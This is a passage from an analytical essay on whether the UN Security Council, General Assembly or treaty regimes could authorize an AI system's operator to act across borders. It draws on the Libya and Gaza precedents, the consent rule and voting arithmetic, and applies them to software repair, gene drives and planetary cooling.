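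A permission with no end date is also hard to withdraw. The Council can change or end it only by passing another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The veto, which normally protects states from Council action, can therefore keep the operator's permission in force as long as one permanent member supports what the operator is doing.

### Libya and the protection of civilians

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters and then towns that had joined a rebellion. Governments were already debating the responsibility to protect, a principle that world leaders had endorsed in 2005. It holds that other states may act through the Council if a government fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide.

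The Council's first resolution on Libya, on 26 February, imposed sanctions but did not authorize force. Tladi, who was legal adviser to South Africa, then a Council member, describes the negotiations in *Security Council, the use of force and regime change*. An early draft would have let states use "all necessary measures" to bring humanitarian agencies back into Libya. A few delegations insisted on removing the phrase and on stating that the Council was acting under Article 41, which excludes force, so that no one could later claim the resolution permitted an attack.

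The Council adopted Resolution 1973 nineteen days later, on 17 March. According to the United Nations (2011), ten members voted in favour, none against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The Council authorized states to take all necessary measures to protect civilians under threat of attack, but excluded a foreign occupation force "of any form on any part of Libyan territory". It also banned flights in Libyan airspace and let states enforce the ban.

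Several members already saw the weakness. India's representative said that the Council did not know who would take part, with what forces, or how. Russia's representative asked about the rules of engagement and the limits on the use of force. The sponsors gave few answers, but neither India nor Russia voted against the authorization.

French, American and British forces began strikes on 19 March. These stopped the advance on the rebel city of Benghazi and were plainly within the mandate. NATO took command at the end of the month, and its aircraft kept striking government forces until October. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that NATO had to continue while Gaddafi held power. France dropped weapons to the rebels. It could cite the authorization, which allowed protective measures "notwithstanding" the February arms embargo, but critics doubted that this covered arming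 one side. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy, and rebels captured and killed him.

Defenders of the 2011 Libya operation argue that civilians could not be safe under a ruler who kept attacking them, so weakening his forces until he fell was a way of protecting them. This is a serious argument, and the word "necessary" in the authorization leaves some room for it. But the argument has no natural limit, because almost any change of government could protect somebody. The states running the operation also decided what protection required, while the African Union was trying to negotiate a settlement that would keep Gaddafi out of the talks. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change. Tladi regards the implied acceptance of regime change as what was really new in the 2011 resolutions.

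Brazil proposed a remedy, "responsibility while protecting", in November 2011. It asked the Council to exhaust peaceful means first and to limit the legal basis, methods and duration of any force it authorized. Those using force would have to cause as little harm and instability as possible. The Council would also set up better procedures to monitor how they interpreted the mandate, and would hold them to account. Western governments objected most to the strict order of steps, because people could die while the Council waited for every peaceful measure to fail. Brazil softened this requirement and then let the proposal lapse, though its ideas on monitoring deserved more consideration.

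In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence. Russia's representative cited the Libya operation as a reason, even though the draft did not authorize force. Similarly, if the operator of an AI system stretches one mandate, Council members may refuse the next one even where it is justified.

### How much power the Council may hand over

Niels Blokker, a Dutch specialist in the law of international organizations, asked in a 2000 article, *Is the Authorization Authorized?*, whether the Council may lend out its powers like this. The Charter expressly provides for it only in the case of regional organizations. As Tladi summarizes him, Blokker distinguishes permitting states to carry out a decision, which is acceptable, from handing them the responsibility for it, which is not. An almost unlimited authorization does the latter. From the Council's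 practice he draws three tests of whether it has kept enough control: the purpose must not be too broad, the permission must have a time limit, and the states using it must report fully to the Council. Under the first test, a mandate only to restore peace and security is too broad.

Blokker concedes that on a strictly legal reading the Council need not supervise more closely, because the Charter gives it so much discretion. He argues from the purpose of the system, in which UN members agreed to let the Council act on their behalf but did not agree to let a few volunteer states decide alone when and how to use force. Erika de Wet reaches similar conditions and also suggests that an authorization should lapse once more than half of the permanent members, or more than half of the whole Council, no longer support it, even if a veto prevents a resolution to end it. Tladi wonders why eight members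 should be enough to keep an operation going when nine must vote to start it. A larger difficulty is that there is no agreed way to establish, without a vote, that members no longer support an authorization.

The International Progress Organization (2011), a campaign group, went further during the Libya operation, arguing that the Council can never authorize force whose extent and form are solely at the volunteers' discretion. Taken literally, that would rule out most of the Council's authorizations since 1990. The reply is that governments that risk their own soldiers will not let fifteen diplomats choose the targets, so the Council can limit an operation but cannot direct it. States seem to have accepted this in practice. *New Book*, the International Law Association's notice of Marko Svicevic's study of the subject, describes authorizing resolutions as having no prescribed format or mandatory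 content.

This argument bears closely on AI. An AI system that chose thousands of repairs an hour, or adjusted releases of particles every day, would exercise far more discretion between reports than a coalition's commanders, who decide at a pace that a council could follow if it wanted to.

### Gaza and the delegation to a new body

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 on Gaza, with thirteen votes in favour and China and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025). The resolution followed a ceasefire plan by the American president, Donald Trump. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) gives authority to two new bodies. The Board of Peace, which Trump chairs under the annexed plan, is to run a transitional administration and coordinate rebuilding. An International Stabilization Force may use "all necessary measures" to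 secure borders, protect civilians and ensure that armed groups disarm.

The Council set both authorizations to expire on 31 December 2027 unless it decides otherwise, and it required the Board to send a written report every six months. But it defined the authorizations' purpose broadly. The Board may take on any additional tasks that its sponsors' plan requires, and the Force takes strategic guidance from the Board and works under a command acceptable to it. Vinuesa argued that the Council cannot delegate the definition of a mandate's purpose, but here it left much of that definition to the Board.

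| Authorization | Purpose | End date | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 678, Iraq, 1990 | Enforce earlier resolutions and restore peace in the area | None | Keep the Council regularly informed |
| Resolution 1973, Libya, 2011 | Protect civilians and enforce a flight ban | None; the Council ended it after seven months | Inform the Secretary-General immediately of measures |
| Resolution 2803, Gaza, 2025 | Carry out a peace plan, including additional tasks | 31 December 2027 | Written report every six months |

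The legal basis of Resolution 2803 is also unclear. Vinuesa wrote in 2009 that the Council had always referred to Chapter VII or to the Charter's chapter on regional organizations when it expressly authorized force. Resolution 2803 refers to neither. It finds that the situation in Gaza threatens "the regional peace", which is close to the wording of Article 39 but not identical. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, published by the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli policy institute, calls the framework ambitious but legally and operationally ambiguous. The ambiguity may have helped the resolution win votes, but it leaves open whether the Force may disarm groups that refuse, as Hamas did when it rejected the resolution, or needs the parties' agreement.

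The Board soon claimed a wider role. On 22 January 2026 Trump and other leaders signed its charter in Davos. The charter does not mention Gaza and gives the Board a purpose in conflict areas generally. Decisions need the chairman's approval, and states that contribute more than a billion dollars in the first year are exempt from the three-year limit on membership. France and several other European governments did not join. In February five countries, including Indonesia and Morocco, promised troops for the Force. The Council's resolution gives the Board no authority outside Gaza, so anything it does elsewhere depends on the agreement of the states concerned. The case only partly resembles Libya, because the Board has widened its purpose in its charter but has not yet widened the use of force. But it shows how an operator can present a narrow permission as general approval of itself.

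The end date is the better part of the authorization's design. The United States can veto any attempt to cancel the authorization early, but it needs eight other votes and no veto from China or Russia to extend it. The Council has also set end dates for its authorization in Haiti, whose government asked for a foreign force against armed gangs. On 29 September 2026 it renewed that force's mandate for six months, to 31 March 2027, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Short renewals make the sponsors return to the Council and defend what the operator has done.

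### Threats other than war

Article 39 does not limit threats to the peace to military ones. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had also become a threat to peace. Sergeev and Lee argue in *From State Security to Human Security* that the Council has been moving from protecting states towards protecting people, including from public health emergencies. The Council's findings of threats to the peace support their argument, but the actions it takes after those findings are much more modest.

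In April 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because members feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution requires every state to refuse support to private groups seeking such weapons, outlaw their activities and control the relevant materials. These duties apply even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Council's fifteen members had in effect made a general rule in a few months, without needing other states to ratify it.

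Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for Resolution 1540 but objected to the idea that the Council could legislate. Lawyers still disagree about whether it can. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that Resolution 1540 and similar measures gave the Council a lawmaking power, and rejects the picture of the Council as the legislature of a world government. Supporters of that power can point out that UN members accepted the resolution and have reported on their laws to a Council committee ever since. Even if the critics are wrong, the resolution is a limiting measure that leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws. It doesn't authorize anyone to enter a country and secure its laboratories.

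In September 2014, when Ebola had killed about 2,600 people in West Africa, the Council found in Resolution 2177 that the outbreak threatened international peace and security. This was its first such finding about an epidemic as a danger in itself. The Council urged states to lift travel restrictions and send doctors and equipment. It did not mention Chapter VII or authorize anyone to override a government, and it did not need to, because Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted the help.

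The Council found Ebola a threat to peace more because members worried that it would set off unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war than because of the number of deaths. Malaria kills far more people every year, but it does so steadily, in places where governments have lived with it for generations. A lawyer could argue that a constant catastrophe is still a threat, but the Council has shown little interest in that reading. Even in a sudden emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic, its members took until July 2020 to agree on a resolution, partly because the United States and China quarrelled over mentioning the World Health Organization.

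The Security Council's willingness to act currently stops short of climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to treat the security risks of climate change as a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It contained no sanctions or authorizations. Twelve members voted for it and 113 states sponsored it, but India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state has a voice. Russia objected to turning a scientific and economic question into a political one. Some of these objections were to the forum, so the same states might accept action elsewhere. But the Council could not agree to request a report, so it is very unlikely to authorize anyone to change the climate.

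### The three actions before the Council

A threat to peace is easiest to find in the software case. If a worm were shutting down hospitals in many countries, nine members could reasonably vote that it was one. Permission to enter machines abroad would be harder to agree on, because each permanent member would have to accept an operator inside its own networks, and some of them keep undisclosed software flaws for spying. They could exempt themselves, but the mandate would then apply only to weaker states. The Council moved from sanctions to force in Libya in nineteen days, which was very fast for the Council but would still be slow for a flaw that attackers exploit within days. A standing permission would solve the delay, but if it covered repairing whatever seems dangerous, it would be close to the blank cheque that Blokker warned about.

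Resolution 1540 suggests a more realistic route. The Council could require every state to make owners repair listed flaws, but let each state choose whether to have the repairs done by the AI system or by other means. The system's operator would then enter computers under national law, and the resolution would mainly stop governments from doing nothing.

A Security Council finding like the one in Resolution 2177 could bring money and attention to a region whose governments had already agreed to release gene-drive mosquitoes. If a neighbouring state refused, the Council would have to conclude that malaria, or the refusal itself, threatened the peace, and then permit a living organism to cross the border. It has never done anything like this. The usual safeguards would also fail. An end date works in Gaza because troops can leave, but a self-sustaining gene drive would keep spreading after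 the mandate expired.

An end date on an authorization for cooling could itself do damage. If the Council authorized particle releases for five years at a time, any permanent member could veto the renewal and let the suppressed warming return, so it could demand almost anything in return for its vote. If the authorization had no end date, one permanent member could keep the releases going against everyone else's wishes, as in the dispute over Iraq. Neither version is acceptable, because permanent members have a veto and the releases are dangerous to stop.

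The Security Council might more plausibly stop an effort to cool the planet than authorize one. If one state began cooling the planet alone and its neighbours threatened to shoot down the aircraft, the Council would face an ordinary threat to peace and could order a halt, unless that state held a veto.

### Who checks the Council

No court routinely reviews Council decisions. Vinuesa thinks the International Court of Justice could in principle declare an authorization void if a suitable case came before it, though he finds such a case difficult to imagine. In his view, the Court could do so if, for example, the Council had exceeded the Charter or violated one of the few rules that no state may depart from, such as the ban on genocide. Tladi likewise notes that the Council's powers are limited in law but may be unlimited in political reality.

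Other courts can review how governments carry out a Council decision. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets, as the Council required. Nobody showed him the evidence or heard his side. In 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it could scarcely review the freeze because that would mean judging the Council. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It left the Council's resolution in place but annulled the EU regulation that applied it to Kadi, because the regulation violated his rights to be heard, to have a court review his case, and to property. The court gave the EU three months to fix the defects.

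States thus had a duty to obey the Council under Article 103, but the EU's top court would not let them do so unconditionally. Critics said the judgment encouraged every country to choose which Council decisions to follow. Its defenders could credit it with the Council's creation, in December 2009, of an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, and the court ruled for him again the following year.

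The judgment would give some people affected by an AI mandate a way to complain. A French hospital that lost a ward's computers to a faulty repair could ask a court to review the EU or French measure that let the system in, even if it could not sue the UN. If the operator worked from abroad without needing Europe's help, the hospital would have no such measure to challenge. Kadi's case also concerned a person the Council had named. Someone who lost a harvest after a shift in rainfall would first have to show that the particles had harmed him in particular.

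### When a veto blocks the Council

In November 1950, after the Soviet delegation had returned to the Security Council and resumed its vetoes, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly will take up the matter at once. Nine Council members, with no veto, or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session at a day's notice. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, but it can recommend force only for a breach of the peace or act of aggression.

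Vinuesa reports that a parallel working group of the Institut thought the Assembly could go further and exercise Chapter VII powers when the Council is paralysed. He disagrees, and the International Court of Justice mostly supports his view. In its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, the Court held that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" and not exclusive, but that only the Council can impose explicit obligations under Chapter VII. The Institut as a whole took the cautious position in 2011 that the Assembly should "recommend" measures.

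A recommendation does not bind states under Article 25 or override their other treaty obligations under Article 103. More important for an AI system, it probably does not make an otherwise wrongful entry lawful, because the Charter lets the UN override domestic jurisdiction only through enforcement under Chapter VII. Even if 150 states voted in favour of releasing gene-drive mosquitoes, a neighbouring state would still have the legal right to refuse them.

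In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly used the procedure to demand that Russia withdraw. The vote was 141 to 5, but Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly had gone further during the Suez crisis of 1956. After Britain and France vetoed action in the Council, the Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force and stationed it in Egypt with Egypt's agreement. The Court's 1962 opinion confirmed that the Assembly could charge the cost to all members, although the Soviet Union refused to pay.

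An AI system could work on the same terms. The Assembly could set up and fund a programme to repair software and send it wherever governments asked for it, but would have to withdraw it when they asked. In May 1967 Egypt told the peacekeepers to go, and the Secretary-General withdrew them within weeks.

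## States that refuse to join

A UN programme that enters a country only by invitation, and leaves when asked, avoids the hardest case, a government that refuses. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", one that has not joined it, without that state's consent. A third State takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing.

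*Article 34*, a commentary published by Springer, treats the rule that a treaty does not bind states without their consent as the counterpart of the duty to keep agreements, and derives it from the sovereignty and independence of states. It adds that the rule is not absolute. The main exception is in Article 38, under which a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as customary law, which grows from a general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. Custom is little help for an action nobody has taken before, and there is no general practice of sending altered mosquitoes over a border.

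### Why states stay out

A principled objector refuses to join because it thinks the agreement is wrong. India has always refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it lets five states keep weapons that everyone else must give up. A free-rider likes the agreement but prefers that others bear the burden. For example, a fishing nation may stay outside a quota system and still benefit when its neighbours' restraint lets fish stocks recover. A bargainer is willing to join but is holding out for better terms. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

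These motives call for different responses. A payment may satisfy a bargainer but insult a principled objector, and exclusion from the benefits, which may work on a free-rider, puts no pressure on a state that never wanted them. But governments have reasons to disguise their motives, since a bargainer gets more if it sounds principled. Motives are also mixed. India had a security interest in nuclear weapons as well as an argument about fairness.

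### Guzman's case against consent

The fullest attack on the consent rule is by Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*. Andrew Guzman is an American professor of international law, and his argument has six steps:

1. International law binds a state only to rules that it has accepted.
2. A state accepts a new rule only if it expects to be no worse off than it is now.
3. A new rule can therefore pass only if it harms none of the states whose agreement it needs. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement.
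4. Many worthwhile changes harm somebody. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, the change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, and the consent rule blocks it unless the winners pay the losers.
5. Arranging those payments is often too difficult, especially when many states are involved.
6. The consent rule therefore defeats many changes that would leave states better off as a group.

Suppose a country would have to spend 60 million dollars a year to stop its factories' pollution, which costs its neighbour 100 million. Stopping it would save 40 million overall, but the polluting country would lose money, so it will refuse. If the neighbour pays it anything between 60 and 100 million, both gain. Two countries may manage this, but with 190, somebody must work out how much each one gains or loses and which are exaggerating.

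The difficulty with the argument is in step 4, because comparing gains with losses needs a common scale. If the scale is money, the comfort of rich countries will outweigh the harvests of poor ones. A cooling programme could pass the Kaldor-Hicks test while ruining farmers who are never compensated, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Guzman would probably accept this in some cases, since he thinks the best solutions will sometimes require some countries to bear burdens for others' benefit. He also admits in a footnote that the whole analysis assumes governments pursue their own idea of the public interest.

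He acknowledges three arguments for requiring consent. States are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. The need to win agreement gives opponents a chance to object, which filters out some bad rules. And unanimity is the best available evidence that a rule benefits everyone. He replies that a partly obeyed rule can still do good, as the ban on war crimes does, and that people would call a national parliament illegitimate if any one member could block any law. He adds that requiring unanimity as evidence of shared benefit also blocks all the good rules that fall short of it.

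The point about obedience applies differently to actions than to rules. A government can frustrate a rule it dislikes by ignoring it, so a majority that wants results has some reason to win that government over. A cooling programme doesn't need the government's cooperation. This removes one practical restraint on majorities and makes the other two reasons for consent more important than they are in Guzman's examples.

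He regards a world legislature as utopian, and expects the Security Council to meet political resistance if it tries to do more. His more modest remedy is for international organizations to issue more recommendations and codes of conduct that do not need every member's agreement, and for other states to press reluctant ones to follow them. He concedes that this proposal is both too weak and too strong. For an AI system it is plainly too weak, because a recommendation might shame a government into admitting a mosquito programme but, like a General Assembly resolution, could not replace the government's permission.

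One of his historical examples is more troubling than the remedy. Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to twelve miles from its coast in 1958, fifty miles in 1972 and 200 miles in 1975. It enforced the earlier claims by cutting British fishing lines and boarding ships. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iceland in 1974, but Iceland carried on. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1982 states that disliked the 200-mile zone had to negotiate because the open sea they wanted to keep had gone. States consented to the new law of the sea, but only after some of them had removed the option of leaving things alone. A state that began cooling the planet could remove that option for everyone else. Since stopping suddenly would be dangerous, governments that had opposed the programme might end up negotiating over how to run it.

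### Consent on paper and power in practice

Many lawyers who share Guzman's diagnosis expected states to turn to majority voting. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, looked for that shift in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law has kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly bypass it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, which rely less on consent and are often strongly hierarchical.

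States never agreed on a global treaty against cartels, but since 1945 American courts have applied American competition law to foreign companies whose agreements affect the American market. The European Union later did much the same. Officials in Washington and Brussels can therefore decide what a small country's exporters may do even if that country refuses to sign a competition treaty. Krisch has some sympathy with the argument for requiring less consent from states, but calls it one-sided because it neglects the question of who should decide.

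Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, see weaker states' consent to existing treaties as little more than a formality that makes submission to power look legitimate. Following the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, they compare it to the consent people give when they upgrade a computer's operating system. The title of Ginsburg's *From Contract to Status* (2014) reverses the order proposed by the nineteenth-century jurist Henry Maine, who thought legal systems moved from duties fixed by a person's status towards duties fixed by agreement.

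Something like Krisch's pattern has already appeared in software repair. In 2019 French police took over a server controlling the Retadup worm and used it to make the worm delete itself from about 850,000 computers in more than 100 countries, most of them in Latin America. No treaty permitted this. Few people seem to have objected, and the computers' owners were better off. But the episode is better evidence for Krisch's argument than for the police's authority, because it shows that a country with the right server on its territory could decide for a hundred others. If treaties become too hard to conclude, capable states will probably act anyway, and the consent rule will then protect weak states less than it appears to.

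### How much one refusal matters

Whether a holdout can stop an action depends on the kind of problem. Bodansky (2012), in *What's in a Concept?*, stresses that global public goods, which are benefits nobody can be kept from enjoying, come in types that raise different problems for international law. He shares the classification with the economist Scott Barrett, whose book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) organizes the subject around it. If state i contributes effort xᵢ, the result depends on:

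- the sum, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, in an aggregate-effort problem such as cutting greenhouse gases;
- the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ), in a weakest-link problem such as eradicating smallpox;
- the largest contribution, max(x₁, …, xₙ), in a single-best-effort problem such as deflecting an asteroid.

In an aggregate-effort problem, a state that refuses to join reduces the benefit roughly in proportion to its size. Repairing software worldwide is mostly a problem of this kind. If a country refuses, its machines stay vulnerable and attackers can use them against others, but every repair elsewhere still helps.

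A weakest-link problem gives a small holdout enormous power. In 2003 officials in Kano and some other states of northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine made girls infertile. The boycott lasted less than a year, but travellers carried the virus from Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem. Guzman counts 189 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and four states outside it. Those four, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, all have or probably have the bomb.

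Cooling the planet is a single-best-effort problem, meaning that one country's effort can be enough. A state that refuses to join cannot prevent the cooling by staying out, and it is affected anyway. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. When cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most of it sets the temperature for everyone.

Whether gene-drive mosquitoes are a single-best-effort or a weakest-link problem depends on their design. A self-sustaining drive is close to single best effort, since one country's release may eventually spread through the whole range of the species. Other drives can be designed to fade after some generations, and these would need repeated releases in every country. A government that refused them would leave a reservoir of mosquitoes able to reinvade its neighbours, so eliminating malaria from the region would remain a weakest-link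 problem. A refusing state therefore has more power under the technically cautious design than under the reckless one. It would be wrong to choose the self-sustaining drive to get around a refusal, but an operator tired of negotiating might be tempted to.

### What an objecting state can demand today

Existing rules on gene drives give an objecting state several procedural rights, but it is unclear whether they let it veto a release. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers living organisms altered by modern biotechnology. Before a party's exporter first ships such an organism to another party for release into the environment, the importing state must have the chance to assess the risks and refuse. Its silence does not count as consent. Mosquitoes, however, can fly across a border without being exported. For unintentional movements, the Protocol requires only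 that the state where the release happened notify affected states and consult them about a response. Lawyers disagree about whether the movement is intentional when a state deliberately releases insects that will predictably cross a border. The United States, where much of the research takes place, has not joined the Protocol.

In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on releasing organisms with engineered gene drives. It calls for case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, for seeking or obtaining the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected. Unusually for international law, it gives more attention to these communities than to neighbouring governments. Such decisions carry political weight but do not bind the parties as the treaty does.

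A host government's refusal takes effect at once. In August 2025 Burkina Faso ordered a halt to the work of Target Malaria, an international research group that hopes eventually to release gene-drive mosquitoes. Earlier that month the group had released modified males without a gene drive. The order came before the group had released anything self-sustaining. After such a release, a refusal probably can't be fully effective.

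The rules on climate engineering are weaker. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention invited governments not to carry out climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small controlled studies. States are free to decline that invitation. A 1976 treaty bans hostile use of techniques that modify the environment but expressly exempts peaceful uses, so a government that cooled the planet for peaceful purposes would not breach it. In early 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up a group of experts on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. It withdrew the proposal after states failed to agree. African governments had pressed for a commitment not to use the technology at all.

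General international law adds a duty to take care not to cause significant harm across borders. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing such harm require a state to assess a risky activity, notify the states it may affect, and consult them. If they cannot agree, the first state may go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account. The states that objected keep any right to claim for resulting harm. On this model, a government that opposes a cooling programme cannot forbid it, but is entitled to be consulted and perhaps to receive damages.

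### The arithmetic of one vote and of every vote

Letting any capable state act alone is risky even if every state means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and each scientist decides alone whether to publish. The most optimistic scientist in effect decides for the group, and that scientist's estimate of the value of publishing is the one most likely to be too high.

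Suppose an action is in fact harmful, each of n actors has probability p of wrongly judging it good, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may act, the probability that it happens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five actors decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem. Suppose the action is good and each of n states wrongly refuses with probability q. It passes with probability

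(1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 193 states independently has a probability q = 0.01 of wrongly rejecting a good action, the probability that all of them accept it is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 0.14. A rule requiring unanimous consent would therefore block the good action about six times out of seven.

Both are extreme cases of one formula. If each of n states approves with probability a, and m approvals suffice, the action passes with probability

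Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of n. Setting m = 1 gives the curse, and m = n gives the consent rule. For a two-thirds rule with all 193 states voting, m = 129.

| Rule for 193 states | Good action passes (each state wrongly refuses 1% of the time) | Harmful action passes (each state wrongly approves 10% of the time) |
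|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | Almost always | Almost always |
| Two thirds must agree | Almost always | Almost never |
| All must agree | 14% | Almost never |

A two-thirds rule performs well because a good action still passes when as many as 64 states wrongly refuse it. Even if each state wrongly refuses a quarter of the time, a good action passes more than 99 per cent of the time. When the error rate exceeds one third, a good action usually fails. At 40 per cent, it passes only about 3 per cent of the time.

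These results depend heavily on governments' errors being independent, and they are not. Officials read the same scientific assessments, follow the same allies and may consult the same few AI systems. As a rough model, suppose that all the states share a single judgement half the time and otherwise judge independently. The chance that one of five actors takes the harmful action falls from 41 to about 25 per cent, and the chance of the good action under unanimity rises from 14 to about 57 per cent. But the harmful action under the two-thirds rule goes from almost never to 5 per cent, because every state is wrong whenever the shared judgement is wrong. With fully shared judgement, all three rules give the same result, and 193 votes contain no more information than one. If states ask the AI system that wants a mandate, or a closely related system, whether to grant it, they lose much of the protection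 that voting offers.

The arithmetic has a more basic limit, which is that it treats every refusal of a good action as a mistake about a shared question. A government that refuses cooling because it expects to lose its monsoon may have made no mistake. The calculation is a good argument against demanding unanimity on whether a vaccine is safe, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a majority may impose a loss on a minority.

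### Recent refusals

In the plastics negotiations, the consent rule worked much as Guzman describes. Governments agreed in 2022 to draft a treaty on plastic pollution. More than a hundred came to support limits on production, while oil-producing states wanted the text to deal mainly with waste. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but several of the objecting states disputed that rule early in the talks, so in practice the negotiators needed every state to agree. The August 2025 session in Geneva was supposed to finish the treaty but ended without one. The negotiating committee met again for a day in February 2026 to elect a new chair.

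The majority of states negotiating the plastics treaty could have written their own, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Plastic pollution is an aggregate-effort problem, meaning that each state's efforts add to the total, so a treaty without every state would still have achieved something. The majority held back partly because producers outside the treaty could have kept supplying the market.

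Shipping is the more worrying case, because the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, does not need consensus. Parties to its pollution treaty can adopt an amendment by two thirds of those present and voting. The amendment then binds every party that does not object, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period. In April 2025 the agency's environment committee approved a plan to charge ships for emissions above a limit, by 63 votes to 16. The United States then threatened countries that supported the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. When the committee met in October to adopt the plan, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

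Adopting the plan required a two-thirds majority, but delaying it required only a simple majority, so its opponents never had to defeat it. A working group still met the following week to discuss guidelines for the unadopted rules. Under the treaty, at least ten months must pass for objections, and another six before an amendment takes effect. The plan was due to start in March 2027, but even if it were adopted when the adjournment ended, it could not take effect before 2028. A voting rule evidently does not protect a majority from pressure on the voters. If a body voted on an AI system's mandate, a powerful state could punish other states for supporting or opposing it.

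Other states have left agreements they had accepted. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change and the World Health Organization, and both departures took effect in January 2026. The same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention on which the Paris Agreement rests. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Guzman had called that treaty a remarkable success despite its holdouts.

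Under Articles 54 and 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no exit terms, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice after paying its dues for the current year, but it left with its dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. In the mosquito example, the departure of a large funder could matter more than the vote that authorized the campaign. If the campaign stops halfway, the mosquitoes may return after people have lost some of their immunity.

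Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any obligation it has under international law independently of that treaty. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate binds states whether or not they belong to the climate treaties.

### Winning over a holdout, or working without it

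Side payments have a good record where the deal is simple. In 1911 Japan and Canada were hunting fur seals at sea, which killed many breeding females and was destroying the herds. Russia and the United States, which owned the breeding islands, agreed to give the hunting countries a share of the skins taken on land if they stopped, and the herds recovered. Only four governments took part (Britain signed for Canada), and all of them could count the skins. With more parties, each payment encourages the others to hold out. Payments are also an awkward way to get agreement to a risk, because a poor government may accept money for exposing its citizens to something a rich one would refuse at any price.

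Trade penalties are an appropriate response to free-riders, which is partly why the Montreal Protocol's restrictions worked. The shipping vote shows that a large economy can also use trade penalties against cooperation. Penalties are as hard to justify for refusing software repair as for refusing gene-drive mosquitoes, since a government that keeps an AI system out of its hospitals' computers harms nobody abroad until attackers start using those computers.

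Under an opt-out rule, a state that objects must act to avoid being bound. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on outbreaks, bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, and they took effect for most other members that September. Opt-out rules also bind states that are merely indifferent, and indifference probably accounts for many missing ratifications. Such a rule is a reasonable way to authorize software repair, provided the operator can identify and skip the machines in a country that opts out. It does not work for cooling the planet, because a country that opts out would still be affected.

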